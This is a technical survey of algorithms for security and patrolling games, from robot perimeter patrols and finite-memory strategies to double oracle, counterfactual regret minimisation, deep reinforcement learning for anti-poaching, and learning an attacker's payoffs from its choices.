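Planning a patrol is computationally hard in the worst case. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) cites a proof that deciding whether some patrol stops every attack is PSPACE-complete. Such problems are widely believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. Deciding whether a patrol can keep the damage below a small positive level is NP-hard. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015) gives an algorithm that comes within any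 chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best patrol, but its running time is exponential in the square of the attack length times the square of the number of places. With ten places and attacks of length ten, that product is already 10,000.

### Robots on a perimeter

The problem is much easier on a closed loop. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2014) studies several robots that guard a perimeter. If four evenly spaced robots circle a 100-metre fence at one metre per second, a robot passes each point every 25 seconds. An intruder who needs 20 seconds can always succeed by entering just behind a robot. At each step, the robots therefore choose at random, going straight with probability $p$ and turning around with probability $1-p$. Turning around takes time.

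Agmon and colleagues prove that the robots should be evenly spaced and should all turn together, because narrowing one gap widens another. To turn together, the robots must either communicate or share a sequence of random numbers. Even spacing and joint turns reduce the problem to one stretch of fence between two robots, with one unknown, $p$.

Suppose three segments lie between neighbouring robots, an intruder needs two steps to get through, and turning takes one step. The robot behind reaches the first segment in time with probability $p$ and the second with probability $p^2$. The robot in front can reach only the third segment, by turning and then going straight, with probability $(1-p)\,p$. The lowest of these three probabilities is highest at $p = 1/2$, where the second and third segments are each protected with probability 1/4. If the robots never turned, the third segment would be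 unprotected.

For longer gaps, a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on the present one) gives each segment's detection probability as a polynomial in $p$. The chain has two states per segment, one for each direction of travel. The best $p$ lies either where one of these polynomials peaks or where two of them cross, and Agmon and colleagues find it in polynomial time. Randomising is useful only for attacks of intermediate length. If an attack takes as long as a robot needs to cover the gap, circling without turning catches every intruder. If it takes less than about half as long, neither robot can reach some segment in time.

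### Arbitrary maps

*Leader-Follower Strategies for Robotic Patrolling in Environments with Arbitrary Topologies* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2009) drops the restriction to a loop. A single robot patrols any graph, the targets can differ in value, and attacks can take several steps. This more general model requires solving a mathematical program that can take exponential time. The method also depends on the assumption that both players are indifferent to when the attack happens.

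Vorobeychik and colleagues compared their program with this one under the same conditions, using one-step attacks and an infinitely patient attacker. Their patrols gave the attacker a lower payoff, which they attribute to unnecessary constraints in the older program. The difference shrank as the number of targets grew, because on a large, sparse graph a patient attacker can usually wait until the guard is at least two steps from the most valuable target.

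Their later paper adds movement costs and several guards. The cost of moving from one placement of guards to another is the lowest total cost of matching each guard with a new position. The players may also have different payoffs and discount factors, in which case the previous section's reasons for giving the policy memory apply even to one-step attacks. The general program therefore lets the policy depend on the last $K$ placements. It uses yes-or-no variables for the attacker's choices. A faster approximate version again restricts the guards' probabilities to a list of levels.

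Vorobeychik and colleagues tested the programs only on zero-sum games with free movement. Target values were random, the discount factor was 0.95, and attacks took one step.

| Program | Covers | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with yes-or-no variables | any payoffs | nearly 300 seconds for 9 targets |
| Approximate, with a list of probability levels | any payoffs | under 2 seconds for 9 targets, near its limit at 50 |
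| Without yes-or-no variables | opposite payoffs | under 200 seconds for 1,000 targets |

On small maps, all three programs held the attacker to about the same payoff, and ten steps between 0 and 1 were enough for the list of levels. The figure of 1,000 targets needs some care because the third program still contains products of unknowns, so its solver can miss the best policy. The figure is also of little use for predicting performance on longer attacks, where ten targets and three remembered positions already took 22 minutes.

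More edges helped the defender, so Vorobeychik and colleagues also let the defender pay to build them, as a border force might build a road between two checkpoints. With 20 targets and a price of 0.02 per edge, the approximate program spent 0.45 on average, or about 22 edges, and limited the attacker's payoff to 0.82. Two solvers for the nonlinear version reduced the payoff slightly further, to 0.78 and 0.77, but spent 7.35 and 3.14 on edges. The approximate program therefore gave a much better result on this problem, although it was slower at planning patrols.

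### Patrols with a finite memory

Remembering the last $K$ positions takes more memory than the guard needs, since most of that history doesn't affect the next move. Kůr and colleagues give an example with three targets around a central crossing X, where each edge takes one step. If attacks take four steps at the first target and eight at the other two, the guard can stop them all by alternating between the other two and returning to the first target after each visit. At X, the guard has to know where it came from and, if it came from the first target, which of the other two to visit next. A record of the last four positions is enough, but it has 18 possible values. The guard needs only eight states: four at X, two at the first target and one at each of the others.

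A finite-memory patrol attaches a small set of numbered memory values to each place. The guard's next place and memory value depend only on the current pair, so the patrol is a stationary policy on a larger graph whose nodes are these pairs. Planning determines what each memory value represents. *Regstar* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with enough memory, such patrols can come as close as desired to the best patrol of any kind.

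Their attacker is stronger than the one on the line of three targets because it has unlimited patience and learns which edge the guard has taken as soon as the guard sets off. No patrol could protect the line from such an attacker if attacks took one step. If they take four, walking back and forth still stops every attack, but the coin-tossing guard now fails half the time instead of a quarter of the time, because the attacker can strike A just as the guard leaves B for C. So unlimited patience is a reasonable worst case when attacks last long enough for the guard to return.

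For a patrol $\sigma$, let $P^\sigma(e,\tau)$ be the expected value saved at target $\tau$ if an attack begins there as the guard sets off on move $e$. With $\alpha(\tau)$ the value of the target and $\alpha_{\max}$ the highest value of any target, the patrol's protection is

$$\alpha_{\max} - \max_{e,\tau}\,\bigl[\alpha(\tau) - P^\sigma(e,\tau)\bigr].$$

Only the attacker's best opportunity counts. The calculation allows for guards who overlook an attack. If each visit reveals an attack with probability $\beta$, the guard first discovers it on the $n$th visit with probability $(1-\beta)^{n-1}\beta$.

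Regstar, the group's software, improves a patrol by gradient ascent. It calculates how changing each of the patrol's probabilities would affect the protection, adjusts them all slightly to improve it, and repeats. Exponentially many routes can reach a target within the attack time, so Regstar works backwards from the target and merges routes that start at the same place and take equally long. Gradient ascent can stop at a poor patrol that no small change improves, so Regstar starts from many random patrols and keeps the best result.

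Klaška and colleagues tried this on 18 cash machines in Montreal and on an office corridor with ten rooms. In a harder version of the office problem, guards never overlook an attack, but an attack takes exactly as long as one perfectly timed round of all the rooms. The table gives the best protection found, out of a maximum of about 200 for the cash machines and 100 for the offices.

| Memory values per place | Cash machines | Offices | Offices, exact timing |
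|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 27 | 34 |
| 2 | 75 | 41 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 44 | 55 |
| 4 | 81 | 47 | 100 |
| 8 | not tested | 52 | 100 |

Memory helped most in the offices, where the guard has few routes to choose from and must keep track of which rooms are due. A guard can drive directly between any two cash machines, so there is less to remember. Four memory values were enough for perfect protection in the exactly timed problem, but only 1.2% of the runs achieved it. The share rose to 12.2% with six values and fell to 8.6% with eight. Extra memory cannot make the best patrol worse, but it gives the search more probabilities to adjust.

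Someone still had to decide how much memory to give each place. Kůr and colleagues automate this decision by looking for conflicts between attacks. Suppose the two ends of the line, A and C, are the only targets, and the guard tosses a coin in the middle to choose a direction. Raising the probability of going to A makes an attack on A less likely to succeed and an attack on C more likely to succeed, by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, so ordinary gradient-based improvement stops while half of the attacks still succeed. The conflict suggests that the middle needs two memory values, one for each direction, and adding them reduces the damage to zero.

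The full method starts with one memory value everywhere and repeats three steps until the patrol stops improving:

1. Optimise the patrol with any suitable tool, such as Regstar.
2. Collect the attacks that do at least 75% as much damage as the worst one.
3. For each state, record which of the guard's choices each attack would make more or less likely, and give the state one memory value for every distinct pattern.

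Kůr and colleagues tested the automatic method on more than 50 maps, with 200 runs of up to three minutes for each setting. It did better than giving every place the same amount of memory in almost all cases. In a two-floor office building, four memory values per place were enough in principle, but no run with equal memory found the best patrol in time. The automatic method found it, and so did a simple rule that gives each place as many memory values as it has exits. The rule was better on large airport maps, but it created too many states on random open terrain and too few on some star-shaped maps.

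### What the attacker can see

All these methods assume that the attacker sees at least the guard's position, and Regstar assumes that the attacker can see the memory value too. In *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see the guard's current position but hide the memory state. In a university building in Coimbra with 18 patrol locations, adding these hidden states raised the lowest probability of catching an attacker from 6% to 26%. On a map of 12 police locations in San Francisco, where every pair has a direct connection, it rose only from 17.3% to 18.1%.

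The hidden states can also mislead the attacker. If an attacker counts how often the guard moves from each place to each neighbour, the estimates converge to those of an ordinary patrol without memory. In Coimbra, such an attacker would expect to be caught at least 6% of the time but would actually be caught at least 26% of the time.

These gains depend heavily on the attacker ignoring the guard's recent path. In a corridor with 20 locations, the best memoryless patrol that John and colleagues consider takes about 122 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen location, while their patrol with hidden states takes about 13. The faster patrol walks from one end to the other and back, and its hidden state is just the direction of travel. Anyone who watches two consecutive steps can see the direction and predict every later move. The 26% in Coimbra is also an average over the hidden states possible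 at the guard's current location, so an attacker who remembers the last few locations might do better.

In *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026), the attacker sees the drone's position and remembers its whole path, but does not see its battery level. The attacker can still infer something about the battery from the path, since a drone that has been flying for a long time must soon return to base. The defender therefore has to consider what each move reveals as well as what it protects.

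The attacker may also decide how long to stay. In *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024), a burglar collects something at every step and is penalized if the guard arrives. Without a penalty, the burglar has no reason to leave early. If the gain per step is also constant, the burglar's payoff is that gain multiplied by the average time until the guard's next visit, so the defender wants short average waits and gains nothing more by making them unpredictable. With a heavy penalty, even a small chance of capture deters the burglar, and irregular visits become valuable. Yang and colleagues therefore design patrols that balance speed against randomness according to the penalty.

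## Planning over sequences of moves in large games

In the patrolling games on graphs, the attacker can see the guard and strikes once. In many pursuits, neither side sees the other, and each must use tracks, alarms or their absence to decide where to go next. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2019), in *A Generic Metaheuristic Approach to Sequential Security Games*, test solvers on a border search of this kind. An intruder moves through a network towards a target while several guards patrol parts of it. A guard who reaches a place the intruder has already visited will find traces there, unless the intruder spent an extra step erasing them. Their other test games are an interception in a warehouse, where the guard wins by meeting the intruder before the intruder reaches a target, and a computer security game called FlipIt, in which two players secretly take over parts of a network.

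An extensive-form game can represent all of these. An information set is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart. For example, a guard who finds no traces cannot tell whether the intruder went elsewhere or erased them.

A complete strategy specifies a move for every information set. Suppose a guard has two possible moves at each step and sees either tracks or clear ground after each move. A three-step patrol then has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 information sets and about 2.1 million strategies. A ten-step patrol has 349,525 information sets, and the number of strategies has more than 100,000 digits. Many of these strategies differ only in situations that the guard's own earlier moves rule out. Treating those strategies as the same still leaves $2^{1023}$ for the ten-step patrol, a number with 308 digits.

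### The sequence form

The sequence form avoids listing strategies by using one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves and observations.

Take a two-step patrol with a north gate and a south gate. In the first step, the intruder enters by one gate and the guard goes to one gate. The intruder then either runs on, leaving tracks, or stays for the second step to cover them. A guard who finds tracks follows them and catches the intruder half the time. A guard who finds clear ground has two options:

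- Searching around the gate catches an intruder who is still there covering tracks.
- Crossing to the other gate reveals the tracks of an intruder who ran from there, which again leads to a capture half the time. It is too late to catch an intruder who covered them.

Let $x(N)$ be the probability that the guard goes north, and let $x(N,\text{search})$ be that probability multiplied by the probability of searching if the ground is clear. The other variables follow the same pattern. They satisfy

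$$
\begin{aligned}
x(N)+x(S)&=1,\\
x(N,\text{search})+x(N,\text{cross})&=x(N),\\
x(S,\text{search})+x(S,\text{cross})&=x(S).
\end{aligned}
$$

If the guard wants the highest probability of capture, $v$, that holds against every plan of the intruder, the remaining constraints are

$$
\begin{aligned}
v&\le \tfrac12 x(N)+\tfrac12 x(S,\text{cross}) &&\text{(runs from the north gate)},\\
v&\le \tfrac12 x(S)+\tfrac12 x(N,\text{cross}) &&\text{(runs from the south gate)},\\
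v&\le x(N,\text{search}) &&\text{(covers tracks at the north gate)},\\
v&\le x(S,\text{search}) &&\text{(covers tracks at the south gate)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a linear program. In the solution, the guard goes to each gate with probability 1/2, the two search variables are each 1/3, and the two crossing variables are each 1/6. A guard who finds clear ground should therefore search two thirds of the time (1/3 divided by 1/2). The guard then catches the intruder with probability 1/3, whatever the intruder does. A guard who always searched would catch a running intruder only a quarter of the time.

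If the intruder also makes several decisions, listing the intruder's plans becomes impractical too. The program then has one value for each of the intruder's information sets and links these values backwards from the end of the game, as in an MDP.

The constraints resemble the flow constraints in the Metro program, but a sequence records the player's history, whereas a Metro state merges all the routes that lead to it. The sequence form also requires players to remember everything they did and saw. The program grows in proportion to the size of the tree, which grows exponentially with the length of the game. In the ten-step patrol above, the guard alone has 699,050 sequences.

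### Commitment in game trees

The linear program relies on the players having opposite payoffs. Without that assumption, the best commitment is usually much harder to find. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) presents results that Letchford and Conitzer published in 2010, classifying the problem by type of game. In the table, "merged histories" means that different routes can lead to the same position, and the defender must act the same way there regardless of the route. "Efficient" means solvable in polynomial time.

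| Type of game | Commitment without randomising | Randomised commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Hidden moves, no chance | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Visible moves, no chance, two players | Efficient | Efficient |
| Visible moves, no chance, three or more players | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Merged histories, visible moves, no chance, two players | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Merged histories, visible moves, no chance, three or more players | NP-hard | NP-hard |

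The table covers games in which the defender can commit everywhere at no cost. If commitment is costly or possible only at some points, the problem without randomising can still be solved efficiently on ordinary trees but becomes NP-hard with merged histories. Letchford leaves open the case where one of two players makes a randomised commitment on an ordinary tree.

The efficient algorithms work backwards and record which outcomes the defender can bring about from each point. Suppose a thief chooses between a shop, worth 1 to the thief, and a warehouse. At the warehouse, the defender can either pursue the thief, who then gets −1, or do nothing, and the thief gets 2. The defender can make the thief choose the shop by committing to pursuit, or bring about an undisturbed warehouse theft by committing to do nothing. The defender cannot bring about a pursuit, because the thief would rather take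 1 from the shop. The defender then picks the best achievable outcome. If the defender can randomise, the algorithms record line segments of achievable payoff pairs instead of single outcomes.

Chance moves make planning difficult because the attacker weighs all the threats together before entering the uncertain part of the game. This leads to the same knapsack problem as in stochastic games.

Most realistic patrols include hidden moves, delays or both, so they fall into the hard rows unless the two players' payoffs are opposites. Żychowski and Mańdziuk describe an exact method from 2015 that combines the sequence form with yes-or-no variables for the attacker's choices. A later method first lets the defender send signals, which gives a linear program, and then restricts the signals until none are left.

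Their own method, EASG, does not guarantee an optimal strategy. It starts with random patrol plans, merges pairs of them into mixtures, changes some moves at random and favours the mixtures that give the defender the highest payoff against the attacker's best response. It found optimal or nearly optimal strategies in the vast majority of 300 test games and scaled better than the exact methods. The warehouse games in this set had three to eight steps, and their game trees had from about a hundred to a hundred million nodes.

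### Double oracle

Even a compact program can be too large to solve, although most of its strategies may be useless. Double oracle starts with a few strategies and adds others only when a player would benefit from them. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for a robot that must cross a room while an opponent watches through hidden sensors. The robot is the attacker in this game, and the opponent is the defender.

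Each placement of the sensors gives the robot's MDP a different set of costs, because being seen is costly. If the robot knew the placement, or just the probability of each placement, finding the best path would be an ordinary planning problem. If the robot's path probabilities were known, the opponent could likewise find the best placement. The method combines these two easy problems:

1. Start with one strategy for each player.
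2. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the strategies found so far.
3. Find each player's best response, from all possible strategies, to the other's mixture in the small game.
4. Add the new strategies and repeat until neither player gains from a best response.

Adding a kiosk worth 1/2 to the earlier game, which had a bank worth 2 and a shop worth 1, shows how this works. The method starts with a small game in which the guard can only go to the bank and the attacker can only attack the bank. The attacker's best response is the shop, so the method adds it to the attacker's options. The attacker then always chooses the shop, and the guard's best response is to go there too, so the method adds it to the guard's options. With both players able to choose the bank or the shop, the guard spends two thirds of the time at the bank, and the attacker averages 2/3. The kiosk would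 give the attacker only 1/2, and the guard has no reason to go there either, so the method stops without adding it.

Each round also gives bounds on the value of the full game, measured as the attacker's payoff. The attacker's best response to the guard's current mixture gives an upper bound, and the guard's best response to the attacker's current mixture gives a lower bound. A planner can stop once the two bounds are close enough.

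McMahan and colleagues compared double oracle with solving the full linear program on a 1 GHz computer with 512 MB of memory.

| Map (cells) | Sensor placements | Linear program (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
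| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 | 15 |

The largest gaps in running time arose partly because the linear program ran short of memory, and the double oracle times exclude some of the overhead of calling the solver. Even so, double oracle was more than ten times as fast as the linear program on the smallest map. It works well here because few strategies matter. In one solution, four of the 32 possible sensor placements accounted for 99% of the probability.

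Double oracle is not always this fast. On some game trees, it needs exponentially many rounds if it chooses badly between equally good strategies. McMahan and colleagues' model also assumes that the robot cannot tell when a sensor is watching. If it could, it might test a route before using it, and planning would become much harder.

### Adding moves instead of whole plans

A best response in a long game is a complete plan, and the solution may need to mix many such plans. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) therefore combines double oracle with the sequence form. The algorithm solves a smaller game that allows only selected sequences of moves, and each round adds sequences from the players' best responses.

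The game can be represented even more compactly if neither player observes the other during play. In Bošanský, Jiang and colleagues' *Combining Compact Representation and Incremental Generation in Large Games with Sequential Strategies* (2015), each player has a separate MDP, and the total payoff is a sum over pairs of their moves. This separability allows flow constraints like those in the Metro program to represent each player's strategy without recording the player's history. On a map of only 3 × 6 places, one player who remembered every step would have more than two million states.

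Their version of double oracle adds individual moves to the small game. Wherever the small game does not yet give a player a choice, the player follows a fixed default, such as the first available move. This needs care because several routes can lead to the same state. For example, the small game may already include a choice at a crossing that the guard reaches from the west. If the default moves also bring the guard there from the east, the small game has to count those arrivals too, or the flow out of the crossing will not match the flow into it. The algorithm checks for such connections and adds the missing moves.

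### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Another way to avoid a large linear program is to let both players improve gradually by playing against each other in a computer. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which researchers developed largely for poker, keeps a score for every action at every decision point. The score increases when the action would have paid more than the player's current mixture. In a variant called CFR+, the score of action $a$ in state $s$ after round $t$ is

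$$Q_t(s,a)=\max\{0,\;Q_{t-1}(s,a)+v_t(s,a)-v_t(s)\},$$

where $v_t(s,a)$ is the value of the action against the opponent's current strategy and $v_t(s)$ is the value of the current mixture. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 75% and 25%. When the payoffs are opposites, the players' average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium.

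In *Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Sequential Security Games*, Lisý, Davis and Bowling (2016) adapted CFR+ to games in which each player has a separate MDP. They had to show that it still works when players forget how they reached a state. Their published proof contained an error, which they acknowledged in an appendix that gives a new proof of convergence. The new proof shows that the regrets for different routes to the same state are proportional, so reducing their sum reduces each of them.

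They compared CFR+ with a linear program and with Bošanský and colleagues' double oracle on two problems. In the first, an evader crosses a grid while a patroller tries to meet the evader and return to base in time. In the second, an inspector checks tickets on a train line, with a 10% chance of missing a train or a stop. The table gives results for the largest games, where the target was to come within 0.01 of an equilibrium.

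| Game | States for the two players | CFR+ | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a 12 × 24 grid | 5,041 and 6,118 | 119 minutes | almost 10 hours (double oracle) |
| Inspecting 30 stations | 4,699 and 15,362 | 74 minutes | 226 minutes (linear program) |

An error of 0.01 in the ticket game amounts to about $3 in total revenue from 30,000 passengers, far less than the likely error in the model. At a precision of 0.001 in the crossing game, double oracle was faster even on the smallest grid, because it starts slowly but finishes quickly. In the ticket game, it was always slower than the linear program. The best solver therefore depends on the game and the precision needed.

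A defender may also want a strategy that meets conditions other than a high average payoff. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) extends counterfactual regret minimisation to handle any convex constraints on the strategy and uses it to limit risk in security games.

### Rangers who follow footprints

These methods need to visit the whole tree or compute exact best responses, which becomes impossible in long games with many observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) replaces exact best responses with ones that a neural network learns. The rules of the game are known, so the paper's algorithm, DeDOL, does all its reinforcement learning in a simulator. It does not address the separate problem of learning when the transition probabilities are unknown.

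In this game, a ranger and a poacher move around a grid, and each leaves footprints that the other can see only from the same cell. The poacher enters at a random entry point and sets snares, which catch animals with a known probability at each step. The ranger gains by catching the poacher and removing snares, and loses when a snare catches an animal. The poacher's payoffs are the opposite. The game already has more than $10^{20}$ information sets on a 5 × 5 grid with 25 steps.

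DeDOL follows the steps of double oracle but trains a deep Q-network for each best response. The network takes in a map of the footprints seen so far, the player's position, the time and the chance of success for snares in each cell. It estimates the long-run payoff $Q(s,a)$ of each action, and training moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. Wang and colleagues use a refinement in which one copy of the network chooses the next action and another estimates its value, which makes training more stable.

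A plain version of this scheme, called PSRO, starts with random networks and wastes several slow rounds on poor strategies. DeDOL makes three changes:

- **Better starting points.** The ranger initially walks along the boundary until footprints appear and then follows them. The poacher begins with a random walk that experts on poaching helped to tune.
- **More varied opponents.** During training, the opponent uses the current equilibrium mixture 85% of the time and otherwise picks one of its existing strategies at random. On two 3 × 3 maps, this raised the ranger's payoff from 0.60 to 0.73 and from 0.12 to 0.64.
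- **Separate training for each entry point.** The ranger first learns to deal with a poacher who always enters at the same place. The algorithm then combines the resulting strategies and continues training on the full game.

The table gives the ranger's average payoff with animals either scattered at random or concentrated in certain areas. The learning methods ran for one day on the smallest grid, three days on the middle one and five on the largest.

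| Grid and animals | Boundary walk | Plain PSRO | DeDOL | Counterfactual regret minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, scattered | −0.04 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 3 × 3, concentrated | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 5 × 5, scattered | −1.91 | −8.98 | −0.42 | too large |
| 5 × 5, concentrated | −1.16 | −9.09 | 0.60 | too large |
| 7 × 7, scattered | −4.06 | −10.65 | −0.54 | too large |
| 7 × 7, concentrated | −4.25 | −10.08 | −2.35 | too large |

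On the smallest grid (3 × 3), counterfactual regret minimisation beat DeDOL when given the same amount of time, so learned best responses were useful only where the older method could not run. The results on the larger grids are less certain, because Wang and colleagues could not compute the poacher's exact best response there. They instead measured the ranger's payoff against a poacher that was a trained network, and a better poacher might have done more damage. DeDOL also completed only four or five rounds on these grids, which the researchers acknowledge is too few to approximate an equilibrium well.

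The networks did learn some sensible behaviour. Against a poacher following the random walk, one ranger went through areas with many animals to a corner, then followed the boundary until it found footprints, and caught the poacher. It then went to the corner where the poacher had probably entered and removed a snare there.

### When the attacker solves the MDP

In computer networks, the attacker often makes a longer sequence of decisions than the defender. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies an intruder who is already inside a network and moves from one vulnerable component to the next towards a critical asset. The defender places a fixed number of detectors without knowing where the intruder is, and the intruder then plans a route.

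The intruder has until the defender's next inspection, which comes at a random time. If the intruder makes $\lambda$ moves per unit of time on average and the defender inspects at rate $\lambda_D$, the probability that the intruder completes at least $n$ moves is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_D}\right)^{n}.$$

With two moves per inspection on average, a two-step route succeeds 44% of the time and a five-step route 13%. A detector catches any intruder who passes through its node. If $x(i)$ is 1 when node $i$ has a detector and 0 otherwise, the intruder's chance of success from there is

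$$V(i)=(1-x(i))\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_D}\,\max_{j}V(j),$$

where $j$ ranges over the nodes that the intruder can reach next and $V$ is 1 at a target. The detectors thus change the intruder's MDP, and the defender looks for the placement that makes its value as low as possible. This again leads to a mixed-integer linear program. Letchford's thesis takes a similar approach to attack planning, with a defender who blocks some of the actions an attacker could use.

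If the intruder cannot see the detectors, Kouam and Rass assume that the intruder considers every node equally likely to have one. The intruder's route then does not depend on where the detectors are, so the defender can work out the route first and place detectors along it. In a third version, the intruder has imperfect beliefs, which the defender has partly shaped by leaking information on purpose. The defender samples many possible beliefs, computes the route for each and chooses the placement that works best on average.

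In their small example, the intruder can reach the target through node B or node C with probability 0.80, or by a longer route with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. An intruder who sees it takes whichever short route is open and succeeds with probability 0.80. An intruder who cannot see it finds B and C equally attractive. If the defender knows that such an intruder will pick B, placing the detector there reduces the intruder's chance of success to zero.

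Much of this difference arises because Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements, which they defend as easier to carry out. If the defender chose between B and C by tossing a coin, even an intruder who knew the odds would succeed only 40% of the time. Hiding those odds would not help against an intruder who also chose by tossing a coin. The benefit of secrecy in the model therefore depends on the intruder being predictable, and a defender who can randomise needs secrecy less.

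Kouam and Rass tested the method on attack graphs for two robots and for Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. For one robot, the MiR100, most routes pass through a few bottlenecks, and the best placement of detectors was the same whatever the intruder knew. With five detectors, the intruder's success rate was 2.5%, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest routes.

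Unguard has 33 nodes and several independent ways in, so an intruder blocked on one route takes another. Here the best placement did depend on what the intruder knew. Five well-placed detectors reduced the intruder's chance of success to about 9%, compared with 27.5% for guarding the shortest routes. One of the most useful places for a detector was a database on two lines of attack. These figures assume that detectors never fail and that the defender learns nothing from one inspection to the next.

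## Learning one attacker's payoffs by watching what it attacks

A defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs can learn about them if the same attacker returns repeatedly. In each round, the defender commits to a randomised strategy, the attacker observes it and attacks the target that is best for it, and the defender sees which target it chose. The attacker's payoffs never change, and the defender knows its own payoffs.

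Researchers call one commitment, together with the attacker's response to it, a query. The attacker needs time to learn each new commitment, and every query ends in a real attack, so most work on the problem tries to use few queries. It uses the one-shot game, repeated many times, rather than patrols with states.

### Best-response regions

Let $R_i$ be the attacker's payoff for striking target $i$ when it is unguarded, and $P_i$ the payoff when it is guarded. The attacker prefers target $i$ to target $j$ if

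$$(1-c_i)R_i + c_iP_i \;>\; (1-c_j)R_j + c_jP_j.$$

Both sides of the inequality are linear in the coverage, so the border between the two preferences is a hyperplane. The strategies that lead to an attack on target $i$ satisfy one such inequality for every other target. These strategies form a convex region with flat sides, called the best-response region of target $i$.

Once the defender knows the borders, it can find the best commitment by solving the linear programs for the one-shot game. Doubling all the attacker's payoffs would not move any border, so the defender could not learn the absolute size of the payoffs from any series of attacks.

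The bank and the shop, worth 2 and 1 to the attacker, are again targets 1 and 2. Suppose the defender now loses 10 from an unguarded attack on target 1 and 1 from an unguarded attack on target 2. If the guard is at target 1 with probability $c$, the attacker gains $2(1-c)$ on average by attacking target 1 and $c$ by attacking target 2, so the border is again at $c = 2/3$. The attacker strikes target 1 when $c$ is below the border and target 2 when it is above.

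The defender does not know the values 2 and 1, but can find the border by binary search.

| Coverage of target 1 | Target attacked | Border lies between | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 and 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.6875 | 2 | 0.625 and 0.6875 | 0.69 |

Each further query halves the interval. If the payoffs have limited precision, the defender can find the border exactly. For example, if both values are whole numbers no greater than 4, the border is one of 11 fractions, and 2/3 is the only one between 0.625 and 0.6875.

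### Erring on the safe side

The defender's loss jumps at the border. At $c = 2/3$, with the tie broken in the defender's favour, the attacker strikes target 2 and the average loss is 0.67. At $c = 0.66$, the attacker strikes target 1 and the loss is 3.4. Setting the coverage 0.007 too low makes the loss five times as large, while setting it 0.007 too high adds only 0.007.

After the four queries, the defender should therefore use the upper end of the interval, 0.6875, which gives a loss of 0.69. The midpoint lies below the border and would give a loss of 3.44.

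Which side of the border is safe depends on the defender's own payoffs. If the losses were 1 at target 1 and 10 at target 2, the best coverage would still be 2/3, but the defender would prefer an attack on target 1, so it should err below the border. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule. The defender finds the targets that the attacker values almost equally, picks the one where an attack would do the least harm, and slightly lowers its coverage.

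### Mapping the regions in larger games

With more actions, the borders are hyperplanes in many dimensions, and the defender may not know how many regions there are. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, gave the first algorithm for this problem. It applies to any two-player game with commitment:

1. Try random commitments until every region above a chosen size has probably come up at least once.
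2. Keep an overestimate of each region, starting with the whole set of strategies.
3. Query a commitment that lies in two overestimates at once. Its response differs from the response at a known point in at least one of the two regions, so a binary search between these points leads to a new border.
4. Query the corners of a tiny simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) around the point on the border. Binary searches between corners on opposite sides give enough points to determine the whole hyperplane.
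5. Trim the overestimates along the new border, and return to step 3 until no two of them overlap.

The search in step 3 starts from the overlap because a direct line between two known points may pass through a third region and cross only borders the defender has already found.

The first step can take far longer than the rest. If a region contains a millionth of all strategies, the defender needs about a million random tries to hit it once. Letchford and colleagues ignore regions smaller than a chosen size, partly because, they argue, a solution in such a small region would be too unstable.

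*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) replaces the random tries with a check of corners. Because the regions are convex, an attacker who gives the same response at every corner of an overestimated region also gives it everywhere inside, so the estimate is correct. A different response at a corner may reveal a new region. With this method, small regions add some steps to the binary searches instead of requiring a huge number of random tries.

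The number of corners can still grow exponentially if both players have many actions. Peng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. In their example, one attacker action would be very good for the defender, but it is a best response only in one tiny region, if anywhere. With 20 defender actions, the region could be in any of 184,756 separate places, and the defender learns nothing about the others by querying one.

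*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) identifies problems with the corner-checking algorithm. The algorithm assumes that every non-empty region has a minimum volume, that no two borders coincide, and that no more borders than necessary meet at any point. It also assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses whichever response the algorithm needs, although the defender can't control that choice.

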